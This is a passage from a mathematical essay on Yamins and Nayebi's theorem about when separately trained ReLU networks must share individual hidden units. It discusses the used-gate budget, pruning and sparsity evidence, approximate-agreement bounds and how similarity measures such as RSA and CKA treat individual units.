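Yamins and Nayebi describe $m$ as a measure of task difficulty. It is an odd one, because a very intricate function can have a tiny budget. Consider the tent map on inputs from 0 to 1:

$$T(x) = 2\rho(x) - 4\rho\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right).$$

The first layer's output rises from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Its first unit is on for every input above 0, so the only used gate is the one at $\tfrac12$. A second layer of the same kind, applied to this output, produces a function that rises to 1 and falls back to 0 twice, with peaks at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. Each further layer doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers produce 512 peaks with twenty units and ten used gates in all. The budget of each layer is at most 1. If each layer has 512 units instead, the theorem guarantees a match for at most one unit in 512.

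A network with only one hidden layer would need far more gates to compute the ten-layer function exactly. The function has 1,023 corners, counting the valleys, and each needs its own gate, so the budget is 1,023. The budget therefore depends on both the task and the architecture. Deep networks can compute some functions with far fewer units than shallow ones need, which is known as depth separation. Yamins and Nayebi cite Telgarsky (2016) and Eldan and Shamir (2016) for this result.

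An easy task can also require many gates. For example, a single hidden layer needs 100 used gates to report the absolute values of 100 separate numbers. $m$ tracks how many separate thresholds a layer needs, which is closer to the breadth of a task than to its difficulty. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is plausibly broad in this sense. A task that is hard because it takes many steps in sequence may not be broad, in which case the bound constrains any one layer only weakly.

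### A floor that sinks as layers widen

Widening a layer can't raise its budget, because a wide layer can always copy a narrow one, with the outgoing weights of the spare units set to zero. The guaranteed fraction $m/d$ therefore falls at least as fast as $1/d$. For $|x|$ it is 50 per cent at width 2, 5 per cent at width 20 and 0.05 per cent at width 2,000.

Wide networks can still share many units, because the theorem matches every unit that A uses, and A may use many more than it needs. A network with 200 hidden units could approximate $x^2$ to within 0.005 using nine gates, or it could use 150. If it uses 150, any network that agrees with it exactly must have all 150, or 75 per cent of the layer. The budget guarantees only 4.5 per cent because it is a minimum for every solution, calculated without examining any of them.

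How far above the floor a network ends up depends heavily on how it learns. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. To measure how widely the first layer spread its work, they took the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed an effective number of neurons,

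$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

which equals 100 if 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons, with about 84 of the 256 nearly idle. The researchers then rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received one of the same strength, and the number rose to 254. Both kinds of network added by the same method, which treats the numbers as angles on a circle. Test accuracy was 99.8 per cent with ordinary training and 97.6 per cent with equal signals.

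The gap in effective neurons between ordinary and equalised training grew with width. At 2,048 neurons, ordinary training gave 332 effective neurons, or 16 per cent of the layer, while equalised training gave 2,046. When the ordinary networks first fitted their training examples, their neurons contributed almost equally, and the effective share dropped to around 60 per cent only as the networks began to generalise.

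Under the exact definition, a gate is used if it has any nonzero outgoing weight, however small, so an effective number is not a count of used gates. These networks still show a limit of the $m/d$ bound. Exact agreement requires equal numbers of used gates, so the bound would not apply to a pair of networks that really used 154 and 254. Networks can share a task, and even an algorithm, without the exact agreement that the theorem assumes.

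### How large is the fraction in real networks?

Yamins and Nayebi suspect that $m/d$ is often moderate or high. They point out that $m$ should be compared with the width of a layer, not the number of weights, so a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of its units. Layers are often narrow relative to the demands of the task. The image model ViT-B has 3,072 hidden units in each of its MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that work like ordinary hidden layers), and it needs visual features that serve for almost any photograph. They also cite the steady gains from larger language models as a sign that the added capacity is useful.

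The growth in $d$ weakens the last argument. Larger models do reach a lower loss, and a lower loss means a larger $m$, but $m/d$ can still fall. Suppose someone widens the network for $x^2$ from 18 units to 1,800 and the error falls a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005. The budget $m$ rises from 9 to 99, but $m/d$ drops from 50 per cent to 5.5 per cent, so the guarantee is much weaker.

Pruning is a more direct check. If we can delete units from a trained network and still reach the same loss, the budget is at most the number of units left, because adding idle units back restores the width without adding a used gate. Pruning can therefore show that $m/d$ is small, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is large, since a better method might have succeeded.

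Pruning is relevant here only if it removes whole units, not just scattered weights. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes removing a neuron from a language model by deleting its rows from the matrices that feed it and its column from the matrix that carries its output onward. The experiments removed between 5 and 35 per cent of the neurons in every MLP block.

*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports that conventional networks kept their performance after losing about half their parameters. Each weight joins two units, so removing only 29 per cent of the units from every layer leaves $0.71 \times 0.71$, or about half, of the weights. The result therefore counts less against Yamins and Nayebi than the parameter figure suggests. The language model BERT-base lost about 40 per cent of its prunable units and remained competitive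 on several language tasks, though its loss may have risen somewhat, and its units are smooth and have no gates in the strict sense. Taken at face value, these results cap $m/d$ at roughly 60 to 70 per cent, which still allows a moderate or high value.

Some units are idle without any pruning. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on neural activity. At the recommended strength, more than 30 per cent of the hidden neurons stayed at zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). No input in that step crossed those neurons' gates, so the gates were unused on those inputs by the theorem's definition. Stronger penalties silenced more neurons, so the share of idle neurons depends on the penalty as well as the task.

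The optimizer, the rule that turns error signals into changes in the weights, can also leave neurons idle. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found that Muon, a popular optimizer, can give some neurons persistently tiny updates until they contribute almost nothing. The published language models they inspected also had such dead neurons, mostly in the early layers. They designed an optimizer that prevents this. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained with it scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than one trained with Muon, and the advantage grew as the MLP layers got wider. This favours Yamins and Nayebi's view. At least some of the idle neurons seem to have been idle because training barely updated them, and networks that used more neurons reached a lower loss.

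It is less clear whether extra width keeps helping. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) widened the MLP layers of small language models from one to eight times the size of the vectors that pass between layers, and measured how many directions the layers' activity varied in. A measure that includes weak directions grew almost in proportion to the width, while one dominated by the strongest directions grew more slowly. This suggests that much of the added width goes into weak directions. But neither measure can substitute for $m$, because rotating a layer's activity changes every unit and leaves both measures unchanged.

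For narrow tasks the fraction can be very small. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on networks that learned the video game Pong, with a trainable layer on top of fixed random image filters:

| Width of the layer | Active units in each run | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| 64 | 3, 6, 8 | 4.7% to 12.5% |
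| 128 | 5, 14 | 3.9%, 10.9% |

All six networks played well, with best scores between 19.1 and 20.7. The runs with 3 and 14 active units both reached 19.2. The paper concludes that the structure of the task determines the size of the solution. The results support the weaker claim that the task allows solutions as small as three units, and that the number of additional units varies by chance from run to run. In a layer of 128 units, a three-unit solution would guarantee a match for just over 2 per cent of the layer.

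So the optimistic estimate of $m/d$ remains possible for image and language models but looks wrong for small tasks in wide layers. The guarantee requires a lower bound on $m$, and none of this evidence gives one for a large network.

### How to estimate the budget

Yamins and Nayebi suggest squeezing a layer through a bottleneck, plotting the loss as one prunes or disables units, or retraining the network at restricted widths. For the last of these, one could train the network with 512 units in the layer, then 256, then 128, and so on, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and note the smallest width that still reaches the target loss. If 128 works and 64 fails, $m$ is at most 128. The failure at 64 suggests that $m$ is above 64 but doesn't prove it, because training may have missed a solution.

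Another problem with pruning is that the result depends on the starting network. Sager and colleagues found that the size of the circuit left after pruning varied several-fold with the training set-up, even though the algorithm was the same. One would have to prune many networks, trained in different ways, and keep the smallest circuit.

All these methods also count units when they should count gates. In the $|x|$ example, deleting A's second unit ruins the output, so we would conclude from a pruning experiment that the task needs two units, even though the second unit's gate does nothing. A better test would keep the unit but replace its ReLU with the straight line that fits it best on the task's inputs. If the loss doesn't change, the network needed the unit's signal but not its threshold.

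Proving that $m$ is large is harder. For $|x|$ and $x^2$, we can count the corners the output must have, because each corner takes a gate in a network with one input and one hidden layer. Counting corners fails for deep networks because they can produce many more corners than they have gates. For the tent map, ten gates produced 1,023 corners.

For a particular pair of networks, $m$ is unnecessary. We can run the task's inputs through A, record which units switch both on and off, and apply the other two conditions for a used gate. This gives the number of gates A uses on the sample, which is the number the exact theorem would match. We cannot infer from it how many gates other solutions to the task use, only that they need not use more.

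### Many tasks can leave only one solution

Demands can also narrow the solutions without raising the number of units. In *A New Neural Kernel Regime*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) studied ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer, a separate output for each task, and a direct linear connection from the input to the outputs. They considered networks that fit a set of data points exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, excluding the biases and the direct connection. Weight decay, a common training penalty, similarly pushes networks towards small weights.

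Rescaling the units turns this sum into a simpler cost. Each unit puts a corner in the outputs, and its outgoing weights $v_k$ list how much the slope changes there for each task. The network must minimise

$$\sum_k \|v_k\|_2,$$

where $\|v_k\|_2$ is the length of the vector of slope changes.

A single task often has infinitely many solutions. For example, straight lines with slopes of 0, 1 and 2 join the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$. The slope rises by 1 at $x = 1$ and again at $x = 2$, for a cost of 2. A function with a single corner at $x = 1.5$, where the slope jumps from 0 to 2, also passes through all four points and has the same cost. The two solutions have no gate in common.

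A second task has the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the same inputs, so its slopes are 0, 1 and 0. Joining the dots in both tasks takes two units, with slope changes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose lengths add up to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. If the first task kept its corner at 1.5 while the second had corners at 1 and 2, the total would be $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. Sharing corners gives a smaller total because the length of a vector with two nonzero components is less than the sum of their sizes.

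Nakhleh and colleagues proved that connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines is always optimal. Another optimal solution exists only if, at two neighbouring data points, neither of them the first or the last, the vectors of slope changes are nonzero and point in exactly the same direction. With one task, these vectors are single numbers, and any two positive numbers point the same way, so other optimal solutions are common. With two or more tasks, every component has to be in the same proportion, which has probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution.

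The theorem is about the function, but in proving it Nakhleh and colleagues also show that no two units of an optimal network share a corner. All optimal networks for the same data therefore have the same gates, even if the layer is very wide. The analysis assumes a width of at least the square of the number of data points, which is 16 here. In a layer of 16 units, only two have any effect, and both must recur.

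The used-unit budget fixes only the number of gates, so the penalty on the weights determines where they go. Two gates are the fewest that can fit both tasks, but gates at 1.2 and 1.8 fit all the points as well as gates at 1 and 2 do, with a weight penalty of about 3.89.

The tasks don't have to be related, either. In an experiment with two inputs, Nakhleh and colleagues placed eight data points at the corners of two squares, with the value 1 on the inner square and 0 on the outer. Networks trained on this task alone found visibly different surfaces, all optimal. When the networks also had to fit 100 further tasks with random labels of 0 or 1, the surfaces for the original task came out nearly identical from run to run. Random labels share no underlying structure, so at least in this setting the number of constraints was enough to make the surfaces agree. The experiment compared surfaces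 rather than individual units, though, and the uniqueness proof covers only networks with one input and one hidden layer. Even for those networks, it is not known whether gradient descent always reaches the optimum, although it appeared to in their small experiments.

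## What survives when the agreement is only approximate?

Two separately trained networks never agree exactly. Training stops at a small but nonzero loss, and nothing in training brings their preactivations into perfect affine correspondence. Even if they did correspond perfectly, changing one weight by a millionth could break the match. Thobani and colleagues fitted linear maps between AlexNet-like networks, which predicted preactivations well but not perfectly. They also compared neural recordings from different mice. Pairing individual neurons gave the worst predictions, linear regression did substantially better, and a map that allowed for the nonlinearity did better still. The number of recorded neurons and response patterns limited all the mouse scores, so the remaining error is partly due to a shortage of data.

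An exact theorem may tell us nothing about near misses. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found a clear case of this in a neighbouring problem. They study models that turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, called an embedding, and compare it with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible label $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big).$$

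Many classifiers and language models end with a step like this. If two such models give every label exactly the same probability on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's embeddings are a linear transformation of the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that the probabilities can be arbitrarily close while the embeddings are still far from linearly related.

Suppose that on some input one model gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 2, 0 and 1. Both models give the first label the highest probability, but their probabilities for the second differ by about 15 percentage points. If all the label vectors are made ten times longer, the scores become 20, 10 and 0 against 20, 0 and 10. Both models then give the first label a probability over 99.99 per cent, and the gap on the second shrinks to less than 0.005 percentage points, even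 though the embeddings haven't changed. Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found some with similar performance but dissimilar embeddings, apparently for much the same reason.

This construction needs label vectors that grow without limit, so a cap on the weights would block it. Yamins and Nayebi's approximate theorem relies on a restriction of that kind.

### Measuring approximate agreement

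For weak alignment, Yamins and Nayebi use the root-mean-square error of the comparison map:

$$\omega_\ell = \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \big\|z^B_\ell(x) - E_\ell\, z^A_\ell(x)\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

$\omega_\ell$ is the square root of the squared error, summed over the units of B and averaged over inputs. Because the error is not averaged over units, it grows with the width of the layer. In a layer of 100 units, each with a variance of 1, a map that explains 90 per cent of the variance leaves a squared error of 0.1 per unit, or 10 in all, so $\omega_\ell$ is 3.16. An $\omega_\ell$ of 0.5 would require a map that explains 99.75 per cent.

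For strong alignment they score how nearly the map's prediction for B's unit $i$ is a multiple of A's unit $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \sup_{\alpha}\left[1 - \frac{\|(E_\ell z)_i - \alpha z_j\|}{\|(E_\ell z)_i\| + |\alpha|\,\|z_j\|}\right].$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square size over the task patch. For ReLU, $\alpha$ is the nonzero value that gives the highest score, and for softplus it must be 1. An exact match scores 1. The soft version of strong alignment is the largest share of A's units that we can pair, each with a different unit of B, so that every pair scores at least a threshold $\theta$.

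With a free scale, the score depends only on the cosine similarity $c$ of the two units, which is the average of their product divided by the product of their sizes:

$$s = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-|c|}{2}}.$$

A score of 0.9 requires a cosine of 0.98. Units with a cosine of 0 still score 0.29, so a moderate score is weak evidence of a match. In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 45 degrees, each unit of B scores 0.62 against a unit of A if the two inputs are uncorrelated, centred on zero and equally spread. At $\theta = 0.6$ the whole layer would count as matched, although the two networks have no unit in common.

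The score also depends on the preactivations' averages, because it does not subtract them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the preactivations $x_1 + 3$ and $x_2 + 3$ are uncorrelated, but their cosine is 0.9 and their score 0.78. Keeping the averages makes sense because shifting a preactivation moves its gate, but it means that $\theta$ has to be close to 1 before a match is very informative.

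### The asymptotic theorem

The theorem covers a family $\mathcal{K}$ of comparisons, each consisting of two networks and the maps between them at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. The family must be *compact*, which here means that every sequence of comparisons in it has a subsequence that converges to another member. For any $\theta$ below 1, Yamins and Nayebi show that there is a positive constant $\kappa$ such that, whenever both networks solve the task to loss $\varepsilon$,

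$$\text{share of A's units matched at } \theta \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d} - \frac{\big(\|W^B_{\ell+1}\|\,\omega_\ell + \omega_{\ell+1}\big)^2}{\kappa^2\, d}.$$

The first term is the guarantee from the exact theorem, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the combined error. The norm $\|W^B_{\ell+1}\|$ is the largest factor by which B's next-layer weights can lengthen a vector.

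Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d = 100$, $m = 60$, the weight norm is 2, both errors are 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The combined error is $2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and its square divided by $\kappa^2$ is 9. So at most nine of the 60 required units can miss the threshold, and the guarantee is 0.51. If both errors double, up to 36 can miss it and the guarantee falls to 0.24. With maps that explain 90 per cent of the variance in layers of 100 units, the bound on misses is 360, which is more than the 60 required units, so it guarantees nothing.

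Once the combined error is below $\kappa$, the bound allows less than one failure, so there are none. Yamins and Nayebi can therefore state a stronger result for a sequence of pairs whose errors shrink to zero. From some point in the sequence onwards, every required unit has a match at $\theta$. The theorem does not imply that training will produce such a sequence. If the errors level off above zero, as they do when training stops, only the inequality with $\kappa$ applies.

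### The compactness proof

The proof goes back to the two routes from A's layer to B's next layer, which end in the same place when the agreement is exact. Let $\Delta$ be the root-mean-square distance between their endpoints when the agreement is only approximate. Neither ReLU nor softplus can push two numbers further apart, so B's step magnifies an error at layer $\ell$ by at most the weight norm. Adding the error at the next layer gives

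$$\Delta \le \|W^B_{\ell+1}\|\,\omega_\ell + \omega_{\ell+1}.$$

Let $F$ be the number of required units that fail to reach $\theta$ under the best pairing. Yamins and Nayebi define $\kappa$ as the greatest lower bound of $\Delta/\sqrt{F}$ over all the comparisons in $\mathcal{K}$ with at least one failure. Then $F \le \Delta^2/\kappa^2$ by definition, and subtracting $F$ from $m$ and dividing by $d$ gives the theorem. The only hard step is showing that $\kappa$ isn't zero, since otherwise the bound wouldn't limit $F$.

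Suppose it were zero. Then there would be a sequence of comparisons, each with at least one misaligned unit, along which $\Delta$ tends to zero. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a limiting comparison in $\mathcal{K}$. Since $\Delta$ varies continuously with the weights and maps, it is zero at the limit, so by the exact theorem every required unit there has a partner with a score of 1. Scores also vary continuously, so in comparisons from the subsequence close enough to the limit, the same pairing scores above $\theta$ for every required unit. Those comparisons then have no misaligned units, which is a contradiction.

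### How small could κ be?

The proof by contradiction shows that $\kappa$ is positive but does not give its value. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate it for any architecture, though they expect that approximate values can be calculated for standard ones. Until someone finds a lower bound on $\kappa$, the theorem gives no number for any real pair of networks.

Upper limits on $\kappa$ are easier to find, because any misaligned pair gives one. Take two ReLU units with preactivations $(x_1, x_2)$, and let B have the same pair rotated by some angle. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normals, the task requires both units, and both feed a single next-layer unit with we
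ights of 1. The networks then agree exactly at layer $\ell$, and all the error arises at the next layer, where we can calculate how much remains after applying the best affine map.

| Rotation | Score of each unit | Error at the next layer | Upper limit on κ for θ above that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 12° | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3° | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A stricter threshold therefore comes with a smaller $\kappa$, because slightly rotated units then count as failures, and slight rotations cause little error. Replacing 0.5 with 0.12 in the invented example raises the penalty above 1, so nothing is guaranteed.

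The limits in the table also scale with the outgoing weights, so if the weights were 0.1 instead of 1, each error and each limit would be ten times smaller. Since one $\kappa$ must hold for the whole family, a few comparisons with small weights can weaken the guarantee for the rest. A useful calculation would have to fix the scale of the layers first and keep the family narrow.

Explicit constants exist for related problems. Nielsen and colleagues define a second distance between models, based on log-probabilities, that takes account of disagreements about unlikely labels. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other in this distance, the dissimilarity of their embeddings is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. This bound compares whole embeddings up to a linear map, so it is a quantitative version of weak alignment and does not identify individual units.

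### Gates that fade in the limit

The compactness proof applies the exact theorem to the limiting pair. This step is delicate because the theorem covers only used gates, and a gate can be used throughout a sequence but unused in its limit.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest making the family compact by capping the norms of all the weights and comparison maps. A cap stops weights from growing without limit, but not from shrinking to zero. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) gives a minimal example. One network has a single unit that reads $x_1$, with an outgoing weight of zero. Another has a unit that reads $x_2$, with an outgoing weight of $1/k$. As $k$ grows, the two functions converge in both value and slope, but the units still read different inputs.

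The same trick works on the 45-degree pair if all four units have outgoing weights of $1/k$. The error at the next layer is then $0.53/k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, and no weight exceeds 1. At every finite $k$, all the gates are in use and every unit's score stays at 0.62. If we required all the used units to match, $\kappa$ for this family would be zero.

A gate's effect can also vanish while its outgoing weights stay intact, if its threshold moves to the edge of the input range. Suppose the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, and A has preactivations $x_1 + 1 - 1/k$ and $x_2 + 1 - 1/k$. Each unit is off only when its input is within $1/k$ of $-1$. Elsewhere the layer is affine, so a network B that mixes the two signals can imitate it with an error that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

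The need to perform the task limits how many gates can fade. If a sequence of networks with loss at most $\varepsilon$ converges, and the loss varies continuously with the weights, then the limiting network also has loss at most $\varepsilon$. By the definition of the budget, it has at least $m$ used gates. Those gates have not faded, so the exact theorem can match them, and at least $m$ units must score above $\theta$ in networks close enough to the limit. In the 45-degree example, the next layer's preactivation fades to a constant. If a constant is good enough for the task, $m$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no matches to begin with.

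The comparison maps must also be kept from collapsing in the limit. Suppose A's outgoing weights stay fixed while B's shrink as $1/k$, and the map between the next layers shrinks with them. The error again goes to zero, although A's gates remain in full use. In the limit the map sends everything to one point, so it is no longer injective and the exact theorem doesn't apply. Requiring B as well as A to solve the task rules out this example when $m$ is above zero, because later layers with capped weights cannot restore a signal that shrinks to zero.

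A cap on the norms, together with the loss requirement, can therefore guarantee $m$ matches in the limit as long as the maps stay injective, but it cannot guarantee matches for the other units a network uses. This is weaker than the exact theorem, which matches every used unit. If a network approximates $x^2$ with 150 gates when nine would be enough, the guarantee might cover only nine of them.

Protecting the rest requires a lower bound as well as an upper one. Yamins and Nayebi impose a lower bound when they trace alignment back through many layers, where errors can grow at each step. For example, every counted unit must have outgoing weights of at least some size $c$ and differ from every other counted unit by at least $c$, so that no counted unit can vanish or merge with another in the limit. They also show that if degenerate networks have probability zero, then for any probability below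 1, some lower bound holds with at least that probability, though the bound may be extremely small. One would have to exclude nearly idle neurons, such as those in the modular-addition networks of Sager and colleagues, from the count or accept a bound low enough to include them.

Berner and colleagues proved an explicit guarantee for networks with one hidden layer of any width. It covers ReLU networks without biases in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large and no two units have parallel or opposite incoming weights. If the slopes of two such networks' functions differ by at most $s$ everywhere, the second function can be produced by weights that all lie within $4\sqrt{s}$ of the first network's weights. For example, if the slopes differ by at most 0.0001, the weights need to differ by no more than 0.04.

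Even then, a weak unit's gate can differ between networks. Suppose one network has a unit that reads $x_1$ with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.01, and another has a unit that reads $x_2$ with the same weights. The slopes differ by only 0.0001 and no weight differs by more than 0.01, but the gates are perpendicular. The ReLU alignment score ignores scale, so this mismatch affects it as much as one between the strongest units in the layer. Weighting each unit by its effect on the next layer would make the score less sensitive to weak units' gates, but it would then measure how much of the layer's effect recurs, not what fraction of its units do.

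## Which measures of similarity carry information about individual units?

Researchers rarely report weak or strong alignment as Yamins and Nayebi define it. They usually compare two layers with one of a few standard scores, each of which stays the same under certain changes to a layer. If a score stays the same when a layer's units are blended, even a perfect score can't show that individual units match.

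### What each measure ignores

*Linear regression* predicts each unit of one layer from a weighted sum of the other layer's units plus a constant, so it tests weak alignment. Researchers often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, starts with a table of similarities between inputs. A common choice for each entry is the dot product of the layer's responses to two inputs: multiply them unit by unit and add up. The RSA score is the correlation between two networks' tables, leaving out the diagonal. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, in its linear form uses a similar table $K$, but subtracts each unit's average response first and keeps the diagonal. The score is the cosine between the two tables:

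$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

*Procrustes* analysis finds the rotation that brings one layer closest to the other, usually after shifting and rescaling the whole layer. One-to-one matching pairs each unit in one layer with a single unit in the other. Khosla and Williams (2023) designed *soft matching* for layers of different widths, where a unit may be partly matched to several units in the other layer.

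| Measure | Changes to a layer that leave a perfect score intact |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any invertible affine map |
| RSA | Rotations, one overall scale |
| Linear CKA, scaled Procrustes | Rotations, one overall scale, constant shifts |
| One-to-one and soft matching | Reordering (and each unit's own scale, if correlation is the score) |

Regression, RSA, CKA and Procrustes all give a perfect score to the earlier pair of layers, which differ by a 45-degree rotation, even though the layers have no units in common. Only matching detects the difference. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match in the other layer.

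Duplicated units cause the opposite error, a low score for layers that contain the same units. Suppose a layer has two units whose outputs on three images are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and we replace the first with several copies that share its outgoing weights.

| Copies of the first unit | Similarity of images 1 and 2 | Images 1 and 3 | Images 2 and 3 | RSA with the original | Regression fit |
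|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | perfect |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | perfect |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | perfect |

Ordinary regression fits perfectly in both directions, on any number of images, because each copy exactly predicts the others. A ridge penalty would change the result slightly, because spreading a weight over several copies reduces the penalty.

CKA can fall much further. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers from the same two uncorrelated units. One layer has $M$ copies of the first unit and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. The layers are exactly weakly aligned and their networks compute the same function, but

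$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1},$$

which is 0.8 for $M = 2$ and 0.2 for $M = 10$. Matching physical units doesn't help either. With $M = 10$, only two of the 11 units in each layer can have an exact partner of their own. One has to merge duplicates before matching, as Yamins and Nayebi do.

### The part of a similarity table that the function fixes

Since the function-preserving changes that Theiss and colleagues catalogue only add, duplicate or rescale features, Yamins and Nayebi can split the similarity table $R$ into two parts. If $f_j$ lists unit $j$'s outputs on the test inputs, then $f_j f_j^\top$ is the table that this unit would produce alone, and

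$$R = \underbrace{\sum_j \gamma_j\, f_j f_j^\top}_{\text{core}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \eta_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{added by symmetries}}.$$

The core contains the units that the layer needs for its function, and the remaining features $u_k$ are redundant. Scaling and duplication change the positive weights $\gamma_j$. In the example above, 10 copies raised one weight from 1 to 10. The function therefore determines which units are in the core but not their relative weights.

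Redundant features can distort the RSA score even more. We can add two identical units with outputs $(1, 0, 1)$ to the three-image example and give them outgoing weights that cancel. The function doesn't change, but the three pairwise similarities go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 2, 1)$, and the RSA score between the old and new layers is $-1$.

Theiss and colleagues identified the core relative to a chosen starting network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that, generically, every minimal network with the same function has the same core. Their proof assumes that no whole family of networks has a second minimal form. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail in architectures with shared weights, fixed bottlenecks or residual connections. Convolutional networks share weights and transformers have residual connections, so the assumption would need checking for many of the networks that people compare.

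Yamins and Nayebi make RSA usable by removing the arbitrary weights. The simplest way is to drop redundant units, merge duplicates, rescale each remaining $f_j$ to length 1 and average the tables. If two networks agree exactly before and after the nonlinearity and meet the minimality conditions, their corrected tables are identical. The same guarantee holds for corrected CKA, but not for the raw scores.

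Another version weights each ReLU unit by the length of $f_j$ times the length of its outgoing weights, a product that does not change when the unit is rescaled. This weighting gives more influence to units with strong effects, but it requires expressing both networks' weights in common coordinates.

For approximate agreement, Yamins and Nayebi prove a lower bound on the corrected RSA score, but it is weak for wide layers. If all $m$ required units match at a threshold of 0.9 and their responses are orthogonal, the bound is at best $1 - 0.16m$, which is negative for seven or more units. With 60 units, the bound guarantees a positive score only if the threshold is at least about 0.97.

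The correction also requires knowing which units are redundant, and anyone who knows that could match the remaining units directly. A perfect corrected score does not prove that the units match, because if two units have orthogonal responses of equal length, rotating them leaves even the corrected table unchanged.

### When a similarity table does fix the units

Preactivations can take either sign, so we can rotate them freely, but ReLU outputs can't be negative, which sometimes rules out every rotation. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a condition under which it does.

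The analysis covers layers with nonnegative activity that make some target linearly readable with the smallest penalty on activity and weights. If there are more neurons than data points, the optimisation is convex in the table of dot products, so any locally optimal table is also globally optimal. Two layers of equal width with the same complete table, diagonal included, can differ only by an orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation or reflection). The question is which matrices $O$ keep all the activity nonnegative.

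Let $\mu$ be the vector of the units' average outputs. Choose any positive definite matrix $F$ whose diagonal entries are $\mu_k^2$, and draw the ellipsoid

$$E = \{\mu + x : x^\top F^{-1} x = 1\}.$$

Along each axis $E$ extends from 0 to twice the average, so it just touches the boundary where that unit is silent. Dorrell and colleagues prove that $O$ can only reorder the units if some choice of $F$ meets two conditions:

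- The convex hull of the layer's outputs, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them, also contains $E$.
- If a vector $o$ satisfies $o \cdot z \ge 0$ for every output $z$, and the plane $o \cdot z = 0$ just touches $E$, then $o$ lies along a coordinate axis.

A short calculation shows why this works. Each row $o_k$ of $O$ has to give a nonnegative result on all the outputs, and therefore on all of $E$, which requires

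$$o_k \cdot \mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{o_k^\top F\, o_k}.$$

If we square both sides and add up the rows, the left side becomes $\|\mu\|^2$, because $O$ preserves lengths. The right side becomes the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$, which is also $\|\mu\|^2$. Every inequality must therefore be an equality, so every plane $o_k \cdot z = 0$ touches $E$. By the second condition, each row then lies along an axis, and $O$ only reorders the units.

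Suppose two units produce the outputs $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A circle of radius 0.5 fits inside this square and touches all four sides, so these outputs determine the units. If both outputs instead range from 1 to 2, they never come near zero. We can then rotate the layer by 10 degrees and keep every output positive, so the outputs don't determine the units. Softplus outputs are always above zero, so some small rotation is always possible on a finite set of inputs, and the outputs can't determine the units.

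A simpler property can determine the units even when Dorrell and colleagues' condition fails, although they conjecture that their condition is also necessary. If each unit is the only active one on some input, any $O$ that keeps the activity nonnegative must have nonnegative entries, and the only orthogonal matrices with nonnegative entries are reorderings. The outputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10,10)$ have this property but fail the condition, because no suitable ellipse fits inside the triangle they form. The ellipse would have to touch each axis at a corner of the triangle, and a smooth curve inside a triangle can't reach its corners.

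Dorrell and colleagues apply the condition to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. These cells form modules, each with its own spacing. For two cells from different modules, the condition held unless the frequency of one was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, the researchers found a rotation that mixed the two cells and kept their activity nonnegative.

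So a similarity table can determine single units, but only if it matches exactly and the activity covers enough of the available range. Checking whether it does is often computationally intractable for large layers. The theorem also assumes that the layers have equal widths. In a wider layer, one unit with output $z$ could become two with outputs $0.6z$ and $0.8z$ without changing the table, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$.

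### From near-perfect CKA to an affine map

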